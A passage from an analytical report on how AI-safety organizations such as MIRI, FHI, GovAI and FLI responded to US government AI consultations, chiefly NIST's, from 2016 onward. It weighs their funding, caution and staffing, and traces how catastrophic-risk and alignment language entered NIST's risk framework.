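Donors paid for more policy work towards the end of the period. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, lists 22 grants that went almost entirely to AI governance, 14 of which date from that year. The count doesn't reflect the grants' size, but it suggests that many policy researchers got their funding after NIST's two rounds had closed.

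Response records are a better way to compare these organizations with industry or civil society than total budgets, which don't show how much anyone spent on consultations. The five large technology companies responded more often than the core roster, and no civil-society group appeared in more than one of the three lists. This is roughly what one would expect if the number of policy staff were the main constraint, since the companies had the most.

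### Research and private advice

MIRI stayed silent largely by choice. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had spent most of its time on alignment research and outreach to people who might do relevant technical work. From 2017 to 2020, its main project was a new set of engineering-heavy research directions. Until recently, it had also placed much more hope in a technical solution than in governments agreeing to stop the development of AI smarter than people.

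Its donors may have reinforced that choice, since an organization can have millions of dollars but little that donors gave for writing to officials. MIRI (2024) said it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for policy and communications.

FHI and GovAI gave advice in person. In 2018, Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee, and Bostrom took part in several government events. But FHI also responded to every consultation that had a searchable list, so private advice did not replace written comments at FHI.

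Organizations also published work on the subject of a consultation without necessarily responding to it. In 2019, three GovAI researchers argued in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that export controls are a poor tool for technologies like AI. The US Commerce Department had just consulted on that question, but it is not known whether GovAI also made this argument to the department. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) lists advice that Sam Weiss Evans submitted to the consultation. If he submitted it on CSER's behalf, the core roster's confirmed responses rise from 13 to 14.

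### Caution

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of these organizations, said it was unsure which policies to support. It asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty" because even the direction of the effect was unclear.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Their expected benefits are:

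0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. The funder therefore favoured research, training and advice over campaigns for particular rules. A career guide from the same circle, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because they could easily make things worse by accident.

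This reasoning fits the requests of 2016 and 2019, many of which were for research and testbeds, but it fits 2020 badly. That year, GovAI and FLI both asked the European Commission for binding rules while Open Philanthropy was still describing its doubts.

There is only indirect evidence that organizations worried about seeming alarmist. GovAI's group mentioned long-term dangers to NIST only in passing, and other respondents had dismissed such fears in 2016. Caution would have been sensible, but none of the organizations is on record as having toned down a submission for this reason. Joint letters may also have led to milder wording, because every signatory has to accept the text.

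### The questions and the invitations

In 2016, the White House listed "the safety and control issues for AI" among its topics, as MIRI noted at the start of its submission. This gave respondents who worried about goal alignment an obvious topic to raise it under, and several did. NIST's 18 topics in 2019 were about technical standards. CHAI still raised fixed objectives by arguing that they were already a standard, so NIST's topics discouraged discussion of goal alignment but did not rule it out.

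In 2021, NIST turned to a different subject when it began work on a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST (2021) asked for help in managing risks to "individuals, organizations, and society". The first of its 12 topics was the greatest challenges in managing AI risks, and in two others it asked whether its lists of characteristics and principles had left anything out. None of the topics named goal alignment or catastrophe, but respondents could raise either under any of these three.

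In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Englander and Wang (2021) criticized NIST's outreach. They wrote that the agency "needs to be proactively reaching out" to researchers, especially those working on AI safety, and named six organizations to contact, including CHAI, CSET and the AI developer Anthropic. The template also includes comments from two colleagues. In his own entries, Englander wrote that an advanced system might satisfy its given objective in ways nobody wanted, and that decision makers often dismissed catastrophic risk as "science fiction" without looking at the arguments.

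This is weak evidence that poor outreach kept the core organizations away. CHAI and CSET had already written to NIST in 2019, and MIRI had answered a White House request in 2016. Outreach may have mattered more for researchers outside the organizations that followed policy. Some of that outreach came from their own community. Anthony Barrett, a researcher at Berkeley, thanked someone who had posted online to encourage comments on the framework, and offered to discuss people's drafts.

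Whether an organization responded may have depended more on having enough time than on being invited. NIST moved its 2021 deadline from 19 August to 15 September after respondents asked for more time, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The core organizations had also needed the extra days in NIST's first round of 2019.

### What changed after 2020

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was much more direct in 2021. Its *Response to the request for Information* told NIST to plan for "catastrophic or even existential risks" and to help organizations deal with powerful systems that are not aligned with their intended objectives. It put these points under NIST's first topic. It also proposed loyalty as a principle and "generality", the range of tasks a system can perform, as a characteristic to assess.

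NIST seems to have used some of this. In its December 2021 concept paper, NIST called for attention to "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" of AI. FLI had used exactly those words three months earlier. Both texts then discuss the alignment of ever more powerful systems in nearly the same words. This is better evidence of influence than anything in NIST's 2019 plan, because the matching passage is long and the subject was unusual for the agency.

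The passage was missing from the first full draft of the framework in March 2022. GovAI, by then independent of Oxford, asked NIST to restore it. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, called catastrophic risk to society the most important omission. They also proposed a new guiding principle, "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions". They thought organizations would find it easier to align systems with the intentions of users or operators than with human values in general. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the language on catastrophic risk restored.

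None of the ten changes that GovAI's group proposed to a NIST draft in July 2019 named goal alignment, whereas it was one of the five key recommendations in GovAI's comment on another NIST draft in April 2022. The agency and the task were the same, but the 2022 draft was about risk, and NIST had already used the word "alignment" once. GovAI also wrote the second comment alone, with different authors, and AI had become more capable. The consultation's wording is therefore a likely cause of the change, though not the only one.

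ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to explain this change. If Englander's complaint was fair, officials had not clearly become more receptive by 2021 either. MIRI, by contrast, turned to policy in 2023, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and because the public and policymakers took extinction risk more seriously than it had expected. Its earlier silence is consistent with a deliberate choice, which it reversed when it thought policy work was more likely to succeed.

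Other organizations and their staff also responded more than once. According to Barrett, Berkeley researchers commented on the 2021 request and the concept paper. They also commented on the second draft in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). A Cambridge group responded to the concept paper in CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. GCRI, which is absent from the three earlier lists, responded to a separate US request in 2022.

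FLI's policy staff grew over the same years. Jared Brown, its senior adviser for government affairs, was its contact for the 2021 response. A later CNAS profile, *Jared Brown*, gives his title as director of US and international policy and lists formal advice on draft policy among his duties. In *AMA*, in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk introduced themselves as FLI's entire EU team and advertised for a third member. FLI's 2026 staff page lists separate people for the United Nations, US states, military AI and litigation.

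Much of this growth followed a 2021 gift of $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum (the figure is from InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*). FLI had answered two NIST consultations and the White Paper before then, so the money let it expand work it was already doing.

By 2024, a named US policy team was writing the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) comments. In *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), the institute objected that a developer could comply with the finished framework by documenting a serious risk and deciding it was acceptable. GovAI's group had made much the same complaint in 2019, when it asked NIST to delete the sentence leaving such decisions to system owners. NIST's list of respondents to another consultation in spring 2024 includes GovAI and FLI alongside newer groups concerned with advanced AI, such as Conjecture, Control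 AI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Policy.

Nobody seems to have counted the core roster's responses from 2025 and 2026. The later comparison therefore relies mainly on NIST, an agency these organizations already knew well.

### Was engagement low or high for their size?

One reason to think the response rate was high is that few people were available to respond. In 2019, GovAI's seven researchers made two submissions to NIST, one with ten line edits, while also producing a major report and nine academic publications. FHI had a better response record than Amazon, Facebook or Google, all of which could pay people to deal with governments full time. In 2021, FLI accurately told NIST that it had commented on "numerous past documents". Open Philanthropy thought that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on the most extreme outcomes, so these organizations had few allies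 to share the work.

The response rate was arguably low. An organization that thinks AI could cause a global catastrophe has a strong reason to spend a few weeks a year telling governments so. FHI had won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy by 2018, and MIRI was spending millions a year. Signing another organization's letter takes hardly any time, yet only two of the eight core organizations signed the letters to NIST. Apart from FHI and FLI, the core organizations responded 4 times out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent. Cihon himself wrote in 2019 that leading AI research organizations with similar concerns were "conspicuously absent" from the work of standards bodies, as Dafoe recorded.

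Whether engagement looks high or low depends on what it is measured against. If a detailed response takes one person three weeks, answering the three listed consultations that opened in 2019 would take nine. That is about 20 per cent of a 46-week working year for an institute's only policy specialist, but less than 3 per cent of the combined time of seven researchers. The case that engagement was high is convincing for FHI and FLI, but for the roster as a whole there is a stronger case that it was low, because an organization with MIRI's budget could have hired a policy specialist and decided not to.
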